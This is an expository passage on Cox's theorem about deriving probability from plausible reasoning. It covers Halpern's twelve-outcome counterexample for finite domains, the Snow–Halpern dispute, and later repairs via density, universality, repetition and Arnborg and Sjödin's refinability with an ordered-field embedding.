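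The domain fixes the value of F at finitely many points. At most of them that value is xy, and at the others it is slightly higher or lower. These differences are small enough that a function with the required properties can pass through all of the points. Between the points, F can take any values that keep it smooth and increasing. Smoothness is therefore a weak condition here, although Cox relied heavily on it in his proof once he had associativity.

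### Why no rescaling works

Suppose that some rescaling g turned these plausibilities into probabilities. The product rule would then hold in each row of the table:

g(3/11) = g(3/5) × g(5/11)

g(5/19) = g(5/11) × g(11/19)

g(3/19) = g(3/11) × g(11/19)

g((3 − δ)/19) = g(3/5) × g(5/19)

Substituting the first equation into the third, and the second into the fourth, gives g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19) both times. So g sends 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 to the same number, and is not one-to-one. The argument does not use the order of the plausibilities, so a one-to-one change of numbers that scrambled the order would fail in the same way.

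The plausibilities in the example are nevertheless consistent in an ordinary sense. Every proposition has exactly one plausibility given any assumption that is not impossible, and no calculation with F, S and G that stays within the domain gives a second answer. Jaynes's desideratum that two ways of calculating a plausibility must agree therefore does not exclude the example, as long as the desideratum covers only calculations about actual propositions. An objection that the change in the ratio of outcomes 10 and 11 is arbitrary would rely on the rule for conditional probability, which Cox set out to derive.

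### Other theorems that fail

The same example is a counterexample to several later versions of Cox's theorem, at least for finite domains. David Heckerman (1988), and Eric Horvitz, Heckerman and Curtis Langlotz (1986), assumed that F is continuous and strictly increasing and that S is continuous and strictly decreasing. Halpern's functions meet all these conditions. He adds that a version by Romas Aleliunas (1988), based on different assumptions, also fails. These papers were part of a debate about how artificial intelligence programs should handle uncertainty, in which Horvitz and his colleagues used the theorem to compare probability with rival methods.

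Reichenbach's proof, which starts from "or", has a gap in a different equation. The proof requires F(x + y, z) = F(x, z) + F(y, z) for all values, and the example satisfies this wherever suitable propositions exist. In the last group, F(3/5, 5/19) and F(2/5, 5/19) are (3 − δ)/19 and (2 + δ)/19, which add up to 5/19 as the equation requires. The equation would exclude these values if "10 or 11" could be divided into five equally plausible cases, but it contains only two outcomes. With five such cases, each would have plausibility 1/19 given the whole group, and three together would have 3/19 rather than (3 − δ)/19.

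The example does not refute Aczél's theorem, because Aczél assumed that plausibilities take every value in some interval, which is impossible in a finite domain. Halpern doubts that this is strong enough for Aczél's proof. It might mean only that every value occurs somewhere, or that every value occurs under each assumption, and Halpern could not confirm that either reading supplies all the triples the proof needs.

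Terrence Fine's 1973 book *Theories of Probability* contains a theorem about comparisons without numbers, such as "A given C is at least as probable as B given D". Fine required that any two conditional propositions be comparable, that the comparisons be transitive, and that a conjunction become more probable when its parts do. He also required a technical condition that all finite domains satisfy. He concluded that some numerical function agrees with the comparisons, and that an associative F combines its values.

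To refute this, Halpern ranks conditional propositions by their plausibility in the twelve-outcome system. The ranking meets Fine's conditions. A function that agrees with the ranking may replace 3/5, 5/11 and the other values with different numbers, but it must still give equal numbers to tied propositions and a higher number to outcome 7, given its group, than to outcome 10, given its group. The argument against associativity uses only these two constraints.

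Fine's original statement also required that, in a finite domain, all the assumptions share at least one outcome. Fine suggested relaxing this restriction when Halpern wrote to him. For the restricted version, Halpern sketches a variant in which every assumption includes an extra outcome of weight 10⁻⁵. He compensates by taking that weight from outcomes 3, 6, 9 and 12, but this breaks the equalities in the table. Taking it from outcomes 1, 4, 7 and 10 instead restores them.

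### What Cox had assumed

Halpern first presented the counterexample at a conference in 1996, and he wrote that Cox, like the others, had not noticed the gap. Paul Snow disagreed, arguing in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* (1998) that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all values, which blocks the example. In *Cox's Theorem* (1999), a message to a mailing list, Snow located this assumption on page 6 of Cox's 1946 paper, directly after the associativity equation.

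In his reply, *Re: Cox's Theorem*, Halpern (1999) wrote that he was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right about the 1946 paper, but that neither his results nor their interpretation changed. Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, took this as an acknowledgement that there had never been a counterexample to a theorem of Cox. Cox's 1978 paper no longer states the assumption. According to Snow, this was because Cox had by then come to treat degree of belief as a variable with an explicit and dense range of values, which made a separate assumption unnecessary.

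Snow was right about what Cox had proved. If associativity for all values is a premise, the twelve-outcome system violates it, and Cox's 1946 theorem stands. Some later papers still repeat the original charge. *The Cox Theorem* (2006) cites Halpern's example and calls the step to associativity "a logical mistake", although Cox stated associativity as an assumption in 1946.

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern answered that the correction makes the theorem less persuasive. As Halpern points out, Cox's proof that a smooth, associative F is multiplication on some scale has nothing to do with belief. Premises that include such an F already contain much of the conclusion. Associativity is not enough either, because the strong equation for S also has to hold for values that no proposition has. Halpern found that Snow's paper did not mention this second requirement and hardly anyone else had discussed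 it.

This matters because logic requires associativity only for values that occur together in a chain. For other values, the two sides of the associativity equation do not describe any statement, so a reasoner can violate it there without contradicting himself. Arnborg and Sjödin accept that associativity "does not seem inevitable" in Halpern's example. In their view, anyone who insists on it must either claim that no sensible person would deny it, which is difficult, or argue from something outside the finite domain. They do the latter by requiring refinability.

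Cox assumed that one F serves every subject, which gives such an argument a starting point. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, objects that the counterexample presumes a different plausibility function for every problem domain. Suppose a separate problem has just four outcomes, with weights 3, 2, 6 and the missing 8, and ordinary probabilities. Then F(3/5, 5/19) must be 3/19. Someone who uses Halpern's twelve-outcome system for one problem and ordinary probability for the other must therefore have two rules for "and". Requiring a single rule means giving up one of the two systems, but it does not determine which.

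Halpern did not mean the example as an argument against using probability. In *Re: counterexample to cox* (Halpern, 1999), the last message of the exchange, he called himself "a fan of probability" and asked only that people who rely on theorems of this kind list all their assumptions.

### How far from probability?

With δ below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸, every plausibility in the example differs from the corresponding probability by less than 10⁻¹⁹, a difference nobody could detect in practice. Halpern conjectured that every system satisfying Cox's conditions on F and S is in some sense close to one that can be rescaled to probability. He did not say how to measure closeness, and he doubted that the class of such systems would matter much in practice.

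Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The twelve-outcome system is weak evidence for it, because Halpern made δ tiny to guarantee that F would be increasing. A proof would have to cover systems not built by slightly changing a probability distribution. It would also need a definition of closeness that allows for rescaling.

Halpern's example relies on coincidences, such as the value 3/5 in both the first and the last group. Nir Friedman suggested to Halpern the conjecture that Cox's theorem holds in a finite domain if no two different conditional propositions have the same plausibility, leaving aside those that are certain or impossible. Halpern thought this condition too restrictive, even if it is sufficient, because it rules out uniform distributions. A fair coin violates it, since heads and tails are equally plausible.

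## Repairing the theorem by requiring more propositions

Halpern's example with twelve outcomes works only because its domain contains few propositions, so one way to repair Cox's theorem is to require more of them. The mathematician Jeff Paris did this in his 1994 book *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion*. Halpern credits Paris as the first to notice a problem in Cox's proof, and knew of no correct and rigorous proof besides Paris's.

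### Paris's five conditions

Like Cox, Paris assumed that there are functions F and S for "and" and "not". He then added five conditions:

1. Every plausibility is a number from 0 to 1.
2. On any assumption that is not impossible, impossibility has the value 0 and certainty the value 1.
3. S is decreasing.
4. F is continuous, and it is strictly increasing in each input except where an input is 0.
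5. For any three numbers x, y and z from 0 to 1, and any margin of error, the domain contains a chain of four propositions, each implying the one before, whose three plausibilities lie within that margin of x, y and z.

Any system that meets all five conditions is isomorphic to probability. The first four resemble conditions from earlier sections, with 0 and 1 chosen as end points by convention. The fifth is the density assumption.

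Paris used density to close the gap in the argument for associativity. For any x, y and z, density supplies chains whose values come closer and closer to these three numbers. The associative law F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) holds exactly for the values on each chain, and since F is continuous, it also holds for x, y and z themselves. F is therefore multiplication on some scale.

The equations for S must also be extended from the values that propositions have to all the others, which works only if S is continuous. Because S is decreasing, it would skip an interval of values at any discontinuity. No proposition could have a plausibility in that interval, since every proposition's plausibility is S of its negation's plausibility. Density rules this out, so S(S(x)) = x and the strong equation from Cox's proof both extend to all values.

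Paris himself did not find the density assumption very appealing. In a passage that Halpern quotes, he wrote that when one fills in the details of Cox's proof, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost".

### Why two dice are not enough

No finite domain satisfies the density assumption, because a finite domain has only finitely many chains. Two dice, for example, have 36 outcomes and so at most 5³⁶ chains, or about 10²⁵.

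If the dice are fair and the plausibilities are ordinary probabilities, triples with small y and z are missing. In a chain where y and z are both about 0.1, the third proposition would need a plausibility of about 0.01, given the first. But the third proposition has to be possible, so at least one outcome makes it true, and at most 36 outcomes make the first one true. Its plausibility given the first is therefore at least 1/36, or about 0.028. This rules out even y = z = 0.15, because the product is 0.0225.

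Some infinite domains fail too. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and the propositions are about how many tosses it takes to get the first head. There are infinitely many possible answers, each a tenth as probable as the one before. Let A be any such proposition and C any assumption with positive probability. If A holds for the smallest answer that C allows, the probability of A given C is at least 0.9. Otherwise it is at most 0.1, so no conditional probability in this domain lies strictly between 0.1 and 0.9.

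An endless sequence of tosses of a fair coin satisfies the assumption. Halpern points out that density does not require every real number to be a plausibility. A countable set of values can be enough, because the fractions, for example, come arbitrarily close to every real number. Still, he saw nothing natural or reasonable about an assumption that excludes all finite domains, including many that matter in artificial intelligence.

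### Halpern's three variants

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern stated three versions of the theorem that apply to finite domains. All of them keep Paris's first four conditions.

The first version drops density and assumes the equations. F must be associative for all values, and on the scale where F is multiplication, S must satisfy both of its equations for all values. In a finite domain, such functions exist exactly when the plausibilities can be rescaled to probability. If g is such a rescaling, translating multiplication and 1 − x back through g gives an F and S that satisfy every equation for all values. This equivalence is not a defect in the theorem, but it means the premise needs its own justification. The only one Halpern could see was that the equations provably hold for the values that occur in chains. Assuming S(x) = 1 − x from the start, as Cox did in 1978, avoids mentioning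 the equations for S, but Halpern thought this made the result less compelling.

In the second version, a finite domain must be part of a larger one that satisfies all five conditions. For example, one can add an unlimited supply of independent fair coins to any problem. The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in 1954 to justify one of his axioms about preference.

Five coin tosses, which can come out in 32 equally plausible ways, are enough to exclude the twelve-outcome example. If we pick 19 of these sequences, then 5 of those 19, then 3 of those 5, and addition still works for exclusive propositions, F(3/5, 5/19) must be 3/19. The twelve-outcome beliefs do not allow this value, so someone who holds them cannot extend them to five coin tosses and keep a single rule for "and". The drawback of this version, as Halpern notes, is that people must have beliefs about events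 that never interested them, and these beliefs must also meet Paris's conditions.

The third version replaces the large domain with many domains that share the same F and S. Density then requires only that, for any x, y and z and any margin, at least one domain has a suitable chain. Each domain can be finite if there are infinitely many of them. Lotteries can serve as the domains. The dice have no chain with the values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but a lottery with 1,000 tickets does, because one can narrow the possible winners from 1,000 tickets to 100, then 10, then 1. A single rescaling turns the plausibilities in all the domains into probabilities.

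Halpern thought these were perhaps the most reasonable extra assumptions that yield Cox's result. He found a single notion of belief for all domains implicit in Jaynes, who insisted that every problem start from a finite set of propositions and allowed infinite sets only as limits of finite ones. This version also has a drawback, because a plausibility of 1/2 must express the same strength of belief about an election as about a coin, and both must combine with other plausibilities by the same rule.

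None of these versions allows only finitely many grades of belief, because that would conflict with the other conditions. Suppose someone grades every proposition as impossible, unlikely, even, likely or certain. Heads on one toss of a fair coin is "even". Two heads in a row must be less plausible than one, because F is strictly increasing, so they are "unlikely". Three heads must be less plausible again but still possible, and no grade is left for them. Any larger finite number of grades would also run out with more tosses.

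### One logic for every subject

In his 2003 paper, Van Horn restated the density requirement and gave a reason for it. His plausibilities depend on a "state of information", which is everything someone knows about a problem, including hints that make nothing certain. His requirement, which he calls universality, is that there is a set of plausibility values with a member in every interval between impossibility and certainty, and that the set meets a further condition. For any three values in the set, some state of information assigns the first to a proposition A₁, the second to A₂ given A₁, and the third to A₃ given both A₁ and A₂.

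Van Horn wanted a logic of plausible reasoning to be as general as ordinary logic, which applies to any subject about which one can state propositions. It should therefore at least be able to handle three unrelated propositions with arbitrary plausibilities. His actual requirement is slightly weaker because it allows some values to be missing, so the allowed plausibilities could all be fractions, for instance. He argued that people could hardly have made progress in mathematics if every new subject had needed new rules of logic, and he saw little value in a system of plausible reasoning that works in only one domain.

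Van Horn also answered Halpern's objection about finite domains. A finite set of propositions can have infinitely many plausibilities if there are infinitely many possible states of information about them. Two dice have only 36 outcomes, but they may be loaded in infinitely many ways. Let A₁ be "the first die is even", A₂ "the second die is even" and A₃ "the total is at least 8". Suitable information about the dice can give these propositions any three plausibilities. The dice fail Paris's condition, which fixes the state of information, but satisfy Van Horn's, which lets it vary.

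Snow had argued similarly in 1998 that many beliefs take their values from measurements or models, and that nobody can tell in advance which values will come up. Van Horn gives the example of a radioactive atom that may decay within a given time. If the time is one hour, the probability of decay is 0.50 for a half-life of one hour, 0.29 for two hours and 0.07 for ten. Until someone measures the half-life, this single proposition could have any probability in a continuous range. Snow's argument also answers a worry about finite grades, that people cannot feel arbitrarily fine differences in confidence. On his account they don't need to, because they can adopt a number from a measurement or model.

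Another of Van Horn's examples avoids physical probabilities. Someone knows only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right triangle with a given width and height. Van Horn says that the plausibility that the point lies on the vertical side should go from near impossibility, when the triangle is very flat, to near certainty, when it is very tall. The second half of this is wrong if equal lengths are equally plausible, because in a very tall triangle the sloping side is almost as long as the vertical one. The plausibility is 1/4 for a triangle of width 4 and height 3, 2/5 for width 5 and height 12, and it never reaches 1/2. But the plausibility of the negation, that the point lies on one of the other two sides, takes all the values between 1/2 and 1, so one finite problem still produces values arbitrarily close to every number from 0 to 1.

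Clayton and Waddington prove density instead of assuming it, in a paper that Van Horn discusses in his 2017 article. They start from a principle that Jaynes had used informally, that two propositions are equally plausible if someone's information favours neither. In their precise version, consistently replacing all the symbols in a problem with other symbols does not change any plausibility.

This principle is an argument for universality because it makes plausibility depend on the form of a problem and not on its subject. Suppose that exactly one of N propositions is true, and that we know nothing else about them. Swapping the names of any two leaves the problem unchanged, so all N are equally plausible, whether they are about balls in an urn, tickets in a lottery or suspects in a crime. Clayton and Waddington prove that in certain situations, which they call "N-urns", the probability is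 the number of favourable cases divided by N. Since N can be as large as we like, these fractions come arbitrarily close to every number from 0 to 1.

Their proof also derives the condition that F is strictly increasing, and it solves no functional equations. However, Van Horn counts eleven assumptions in it. The renaming principle also goes further than Cox intended, because it fixes some of the starting plausibilities that his rules leave open. Anyone who denies that a lack of information makes cases equally plausible will therefore reject the proof as well.

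### Repeating the experiment

Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox–Jaynes Derivation of Probability*, proposed new axioms for Cox's theorem that replace density with repetition. In the abstract of a later version, *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), they complained that many of the correct proofs do not apply even to a roll of two fair dice.

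Their main innovation concerns what happens when someone runs an experiment twice. An outcome of the double experiment is a pair, with one outcome from each run, and mathematicians call the set of all such pairs a product space. The axiom requires that the same F work there. If A and C are about the first run, and B and D about the second, then

(A and B|C and D) = F((A|C), (B|D)).

This treats the runs as independent, since information about one run does not affect plausibilities about the other.

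Three runs supply the triples that a single run lacks. In the twelve-outcome example, the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 each occur, but no chain within a single run has all three. Suppose that the first run gives outcome 1 or 2, the second gives 1, 2 or 3, and the third gives 4, 5 or 6. Given this, the plausibility that the third run gives 4 or 5 is 11/19. Given that as well, the plausibility that the second gives 1 or 2 is 5/11, and given both, the plausibility that the first gives 1 is 3/5. These steps form a chain with the missing values, so F has to be associative for them. It is not, so the twelve-outcome beliefs violate the axiom.

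The same construction works for the dice. Rolling the pair three times, and narrowing ten possible outcomes to one each time, gives the values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Terenin and Draper's theorem nevertheless fails for the dice. Terenin and Draper tried to prove that F is strictly increasing, rather than assume it. Their proof relies on another axiom, which says that plausibility varies continuously along an infinite sequence of ever weaker propositions. In a finite domain such a sequence eventually stops changing, so the axiom has no effect there. The three-valued system from the horse race, with F = min, is a counterexample. It gives each of the 36 dice outcomes plausibility 1/2, so no rescaling can turn it into probability, yet its rules satisfy all the axioms and work for any finite number of rolls.

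Terenin and Draper later withdrew *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* because of "a critical error" that they could not repair without completely changing the framework. They did not say what the error was.

The idea of repetition survives if we combine it with Paris's first four conditions. Suppose that a double six is neither certain nor impossible, and let Aₙ be "there is at least one double six in the first n rolls". The plausibility of Aₙ rises with n but cannot exceed 1, so its successive increases shrink towards zero. The rule for "and" gives

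(Aₙ) = F((Aₙ|Aₙ₊₁), (Aₙ₊₁)).

Since F is continuous and strictly increasing, (Aₙ) and (Aₙ₊₁) can approach each other only if (Aₙ|Aₙ₊₁) approaches 1. There are therefore plausibilities arbitrarily close to 1 but below it. Let r be one of them, and suppose the experiment that produced it is repeated. The plausibilities of one success, two in a row, three in a row and so on are r, F(r, r), F(r, F(r, r)), .... They fall towards 0, in smaller steps the closer r is to 1. The values obtained from all such r are therefore dense between 0 and 1, and separate runs can combine any three of them into a chain. One experiment and its repetitions thus form a family of domains that meets the requirements of Halpern's third version.

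This repair covers the dice, but it relies on repeated events. Terenin and Draper themselves noted that such events are the core of the frequentist interpretation, and Cox had wanted to do without frequencies. The repetitions can be imaginary, and the axiom does not involve how often anything happens. Still, a voter must accept that the rules for a single election must also work for an endless series of independent copies of it.

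### Propositions that nobody is considering

Halpern asked why a gambler who has beliefs only about one roll of two dice should accept restrictions on how F treats values that none of the gambler's propositions has. The question applies to every repair, because each relies on something outside the problem: unused values, coin tosses, other domains, other states of information or further rolls.

Van Horn and Snow would answer that the problem is more open than it looks, because the gambler may learn that the dice are loaded, or something else that nobody could have listed in advance. A rule for "and" that works only for the present information could fail when new information arrives. This argument is strong for anyone designing a general method of reasoning, such as Jaynes's robot, because the designer has to choose the rules before knowing the problems.

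It is weaker against the gambler, who can adopt a new F if five coin tosses later become relevant and the old F does not fit them. The gambler's earlier beliefs did not contradict one another.

However, a gambler who does this has given up part of what Cox assumed. If F changes when coins are added to the problem, then the plausibility of "A and B" depends on F's two inputs and on which other propositions are under discussion. Anyone who agrees with Cox that the same F applies to every subject already has a reason to accept Halpern's third version, but the gambler can reject that assumption without violating any rule of logic.

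## Arnborg and Sjödin's embedding into an ordered field

Most of these repairs need new plausibility values as well as new propositions. For example, a lottery with 1,000 tickets introduces the value 1/1,000 even if it was not in use before. Arnborg and Sjödin require only that a value already in use can appear in another place. They don't assume continuity or real numbers, so their plausibilities can be any ordered set of values, with the lowest (impossibility) called 0 and the highest (certainty) called 1. They prove that such values can be embedded in an ordered field, where F becomes multiplication and G becomes addition.

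### The assumptions

Arnborg and Sjödin's version of Sufficiency requires all three functions to exist, including G. This alone excludes the three-valued horse race, in which every open question has plausibility 1/2. "The first horse wins" and "the second horse wins" exclude each other, and "the first or the second wins" has plausibility 1/2, so G(1/2, 1/2) would have to be 1/2. But "the first horse wins" and "the first horse does not win" also exclude each other, and one of them must be true, so G(1/2, 1/2) would have to be 1. Halpern reports that Dubois and Prade noticed the same problem in their own example with min.

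Monotonicity means that any two values can be compared, S is strictly decreasing, and F and G are strictly increasing in each input, except that F need not increase in one input when the other is 0.

A third assumption is that the functions agree with ordinary logic when a proposition is certain or impossible:

F(x, 1) = x, F(0, x) = 0, G(x, 0) = x, S(0) = 1.

Together with Monotonicity, this implies that F(x, y) ≤ F(x, 1) = x. So "A and B" is never more plausible than B would be if A were certain. Similarly, "A or B" is never less plausible than A.

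The fourth assumption, Refinability, replaces density. If a model contains a plausibility p and a proposition A that is not known to be false, one can add a new proposition B, a subcase of A, whose plausibility given A is p. Adding B must not change any plausibility that does not involve B. One can also add two independent subcases, meaning that the truth of either does not change the plausibility of the other. If x is at most S(y), one can add two mutually exclusive subcases with plausibilities x and y.

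For example, suppose that a voter gives plausibility 0.6 to a candidate's nomination and also has beliefs about the weather. Refinability lets us add a proposition, perhaps about an equally well-placed candidate in an unrelated contest, that has plausibility 0.6 on the assumption that it rains tomorrow. Arnborg and Sjödin justify this by arguing that the process that produced the first 0.6 could produce the same value elsewhere. If adding this proposition leads to a contradiction, they see a basic shortcoming in the original model.

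Other founders of subjective probability had made stronger assumptions. Bruno de Finetti, for example, assumed that one can divide any event into n equally plausible events, for every whole number n. The voter would then need a proposition with plausibility 1/7, although nothing in the voter's beliefs had suggested that number. A refinement copies only existing plausibility values, although the copies can combine to give new ones. For instance, the conjunction of two independent propositions with plausibility 0.6 has plausibility F(0.6, 0.6), which may be a new value.

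The last assumption, Closedness, says that F(x, y) and S(x) are plausibilities in the model for all plausibilities x and y, and that G(x, y) is too whenever x is at most S(y). Closedness therefore describes a model after every possible refinement. Arnborg and Sjödin compare it to Kolmogorov's requirement that the events in a probability space form a family closed under certain operations, though Kolmogorov's requirement also covers infinite sequences of "or" and Closedness does not.

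Van Horn, whose own version relies on universality, describes this approach as an alternative that uses refinements and independence. He notes that it replaces his requirement about "not" with one about "or", namely that G exists and is strictly increasing.

### How refinement produces the laws of algebra

Cox looked for a change of scale on which F is multiplication. Arnborg and Sjödin look instead for laws that hold on every scale if they hold on one. Take the law that multiplication distributes over addition, which in terms of F and G is

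F(G(x, y), z) = G(F(x, z), F(y, z)).

On the scale of squared probabilities, F(x, y) is still xy, but G(x, y) is (√x + √y)². Although G does not look like addition, the distributive law F(G(x, y), z) = G(F(x, z), F(y, z)) still holds. For example, with x = 0.25, y = 0.04 and z = 0.36, the left side is 0.49 × 0.36 = 0.1764. On the right, F(x, z) = 0.09 and F(y, z) = 0.0144, and G combines them into (0.3 + 0.12)² = 0.1764.

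Such laws follow from logic for particular propositions, and refinement extends them to all the values in the model. For associativity, let x, y and z be any three plausibilities in use, and let D be any proposition not known to be false. By refinement, we can add a subcase C of D with plausibility z given D, then a subcase B of C with plausibility y given C, and then a subcase A of B with plausibility x given B. A, B, C and D form the chain that the bracketing argument requires, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

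Paris needed F to be continuous because his chains only came close to the values x, y and z. This chain has exactly those values, so continuity is unnecessary. F is not defined at numbers that are not plausibilities, so the argument doesn't have to consider them.

We can now apply the argument to Halpern's twelve outcomes. No chain there has the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, but refinement can create one. Let D be "the outcome is 12", or anything else that is possible, and add C, B and A so that

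(C|D) = 11/19, (B|C) = 5/11, (A|B) = 3/5.

Working out B given D first leads to a plausibility of (3 − δ)/19 for A given D, and working out A given C first leads to 3/19. A would then have two different plausibilities given D, so the twelve-outcome system is not refinable.

The original beliefs about the twelve outcomes already fix every value of F that this calculation uses, so someone who holds them cannot avoid its result by choosing F differently where it is still free. They must either refuse to consider the new propositions or give up Sufficiency for the enlarged model by saying that a plausibility of 3/5 does not combine in the same way everywhere. Halpern's gambler can still refuse the new propositions without contradiction.

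The other laws come from refinements of the same kind:

| Law | Logical equivalence behind it | Propositions to add |
|---|---|---|
| S(S(x)) = x | "not not A" and A | None |
| F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) | "A and (B and C)" and "(A and B) and C" | A chain of three subcases |
| F(x, y) = F(y, x) | "A and B" and "B and A" | An independent subcase |
| G(x, y) = G(y, x) | "A or B" and "B or A" | An exclusive subcase |
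| G(x, G(y, z)) = G(G(x, y), z) | "A or (B or C)" and "(A or B) or C" | Three exclusive subcases |
| F(G(x, y), z) = G(F(x, z), F(y, z)) | "(A or B) and C" and "(A and C) or (B and C)" | Two exclusive subcases and a third independent of both |

For the distributive law, Arnborg and Sjödin add subcases A, B and C of D with plausibilities x, y and z. A and B exclude each other, and both are independent of C. Given C, A and B therefore still have plausibilities x and y, so "A or B" has plausibility G(x, y), and "(A or B) and C" has plausibility F(G(x, y), z). The latter is the same proposition as "(A and C) or (B and C)", whose two halves exclude each other and have plausibilities F(x, z) and F(y, z). Its plausibility therefore also equals G(F(x, z), F(y, z)). Independence is not needed if A and B are chosen as exclusive subcases of C.

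Associativity for G takes an extra step, because Refinability provides exclusive subcases only in pairs. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and we want a third subcase C, with plausibility z, that excludes both. C has to be a subcase of "neither A nor B". If "neither A nor B" has plausibility r, then the plausibility of C given "neither A nor B" must be a value v with F(v, r) = z. On the probability scale v is z/r, and we have to show that this value is in use.

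To find v, we add two new exclusive subcases M and N of some other proposition, with plausibilities z and S(r). Then "not N" has plausibility r, and M implies "not N", so the plausibility of M given "not N" is v. We can copy this plausibility to create C. The argument also shows that a refinable model allows division. If the model contains the plausibilities z and r, and z is at most r, then it also contains the plausibility that combines with r to give z.

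Arnborg and Sjödin combine these results in their Theorem 2 to show that a model satisfying the five assumptions has what they call a proper plausibility space. This is a set of ordered values with functions F, G and S that obey these laws and are strictly monotonic.

### Why a closed set of values is infinite

If a closed set contains any value x strictly between 0 and 1, then it is infinite. F(x, x) lies strictly between F(0, x) = 0 and F(x, 1) = x. If we write x² for F(x, x), x³ for F(x, x²), and so on, the same reasoning shows that each power is smaller than the one before but still above 0, so the powers are all different.

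Like Halpern's versions of the theorem, Arnborg and Sjödin's rules out a notion of belief with only finitely many grades. A refinable model can have finitely many plausibilities, but no fixed finite list of grades is enough for all its refinements.

One toss of a fair coin gives the values 0, 1/2 and 1 on the probability scale. Closedness adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, then 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and eventually every fraction from 0 to 1 whose denominator is a power of 2. These fractions come arbitrarily close to every number from 0 to 1, so in this case density follows from the assumptions and does not have to be assumed separately.

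Division gives a refinable model of coin tosses still more values. For instance, if two tosses produce at least one head, the plausibility that the first was heads is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. But the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 already form a proper plausibility space, because the definition does not require division. They illustrate the embedding well, since the construction has to create the missing 2/3.

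### Building the field

By Theorem 1, every proper plausibility space whose values are totally ordered can be embedded in an ordered field. We can then write xy for F(x, y) and x + y for G(x, y), where x + y is defined only when x ≤ S(y).

The proof relies on cancellation. If a + b = a + c, then b = c, because otherwise one of b and c would be larger and a strictly increasing G would give a larger sum. Likewise, if ab = ac and a is not 0, then b = c. This step needs the total order, since b and c might otherwise be different but incomparable. For partial orders, Arnborg's *Robust Bayesian analysis in partially ordered plausibility calculi* (2016) uses a product of several ordered fields instead of a single field.

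**Quotients.** The fractions whose denominators are powers of 2 do not include 2/3, but they include 1/2 and 3/4, whose quotient is 2/3. The pair (1/2, 3/4) can therefore stand for 2/3. In general, a pair (a, b) of plausibilities, with b not 0, stands for a divided by b. Two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) count as the same quotient if ad = bc. For example, (1/2, 3/4) and (1/4, 3/8) are the same quotient because 1/2 × 3/8 and 3/4 × 1/4 are both 3/16. An original plausibility a becomes the pair (a, 1).

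This test would fail without cancellation. If F were min, (3/4, 1) would count as the same as (1/2, 1/2), because min(3/4, 1/2) and min(1, 1/2) are both 1/2. By the same test, (1/2, 1/2) would count as the same as (1, 1). Then (3/4, 1) would also have to count as the same as (1, 1), which would make 3/4 equal to 1.

Multiplying pairs is easy: the product of (a, b) and (c, d) is (ac, bd). To compare them, one checks whether ad is less than bc. Addition is harder. The usual rule for fractions gives (ad + bc, bd), but ad + bc may have no value. On the probability scale, for example, 3/4 + 3/4 would be more than 1, and no plausibility is. The remedy is to multiply both entries by a small enough plausibility e, which does not change the quotient:

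(a, b) + (c, d) = (ead + ebc, ebd).

For 3/4 + 3/4, the scaling factor e = 1/2 is enough. The sum is (3/8 + 3/8, 1/2) = (3/4, 1/2), which stands for 3/2. To add 2/3 and 3/4, we take the pairs (1/2, 3/4) and (3/4, 1). The usual rule would require 1/2 + 9/16 = 17/16, which is too large. With e = 1/2, the sum is (1/4 + 9/32, 3/8) = (17/32, 3/8), which stands for 17/12, the correct sum.

A suitable factor exists if some plausibility e lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let f be the smaller of e and S(e). Then fa + fb has a value for all plausibilities a and b. To see this, suppose that b is at least as large as a. The sum eb + S(e)b has a value by the distributive law, because e + S(e) has one. Also, fa is no larger than eb, and fb is no larger than S(e)b. If a sum of two plausibilities has a value, then so does the sum of any two that are no larger, so fa + fb has a value.

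For longer sums, one scales in stages. With f = 1/2, any two terms can be added after multiplying by 1/2, any three or four after multiplying by 1/4, and so on. Three copies of 1/4, for example, add up to 3/4, and two copies add up to 1/2. This is where the pair for 2/3 came from: for a small enough x, 2/3 is (x + x, x + x + x). The same method produces every non-negative fraction from any x strictly between 0 and 1 that is small enough. (If 0 and 1 are the only plausibilities, the system is ordinary logic without any uncertainty, and its two values fit into the rationals directly.)

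**Differences.** So far every number is zero or positive. Negative numbers come from a second kind of pair, in which p and q are quotients and the pair stands for p − q. The pairs for p − q and r − s count as the same if p + s = q + r. For example, 0 − 3/4 and 1/4 − 1 both stand for −3/4. The rules for these pairs are the ones that school algebra suggests:

(p − q) + (r − s) = (p + r) − (q + s)

(p − q)(r − s) = (pr + qs) − (ps + qr).

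Each right side uses only sums and products of quotients, and these sums and products are already defined for all quotients. The difference p − q is less than r − s exactly when p + s is less than q + r.

**Fractions of differences.** These two steps produce an ordered integral domain, a system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and a compatible order, in which a product is zero only if one of its factors is. The integers are the standard example, so such a system may lack division. Arnborg and Sjödin then cite a textbook theorem that every ordered integral domain fits inside an ordered field, its field of fractions. The proof again forms quotients of pairs, as in the construction of the rationals from the integers.

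In this case, though, the last step adds nothing new. Suppose that p − q is positive, and write p and q as pairs with a common second entry, (a, c) and (b, c), where a is larger than b. The plausibility S(S(a) + b) is a − b. With a = 3/4 and b = 1/2, for instance, it is S(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/4. So p − q is the quotient (a − b, c), and its inverse is (c, a − b). The same argument works for a negative difference, apart from the sign, so every nonzero difference already has an inverse. For the fractions with powers of 2, the first step produces all the non-negative rationals, the second adds the negative ones, and the rationals are already a field.

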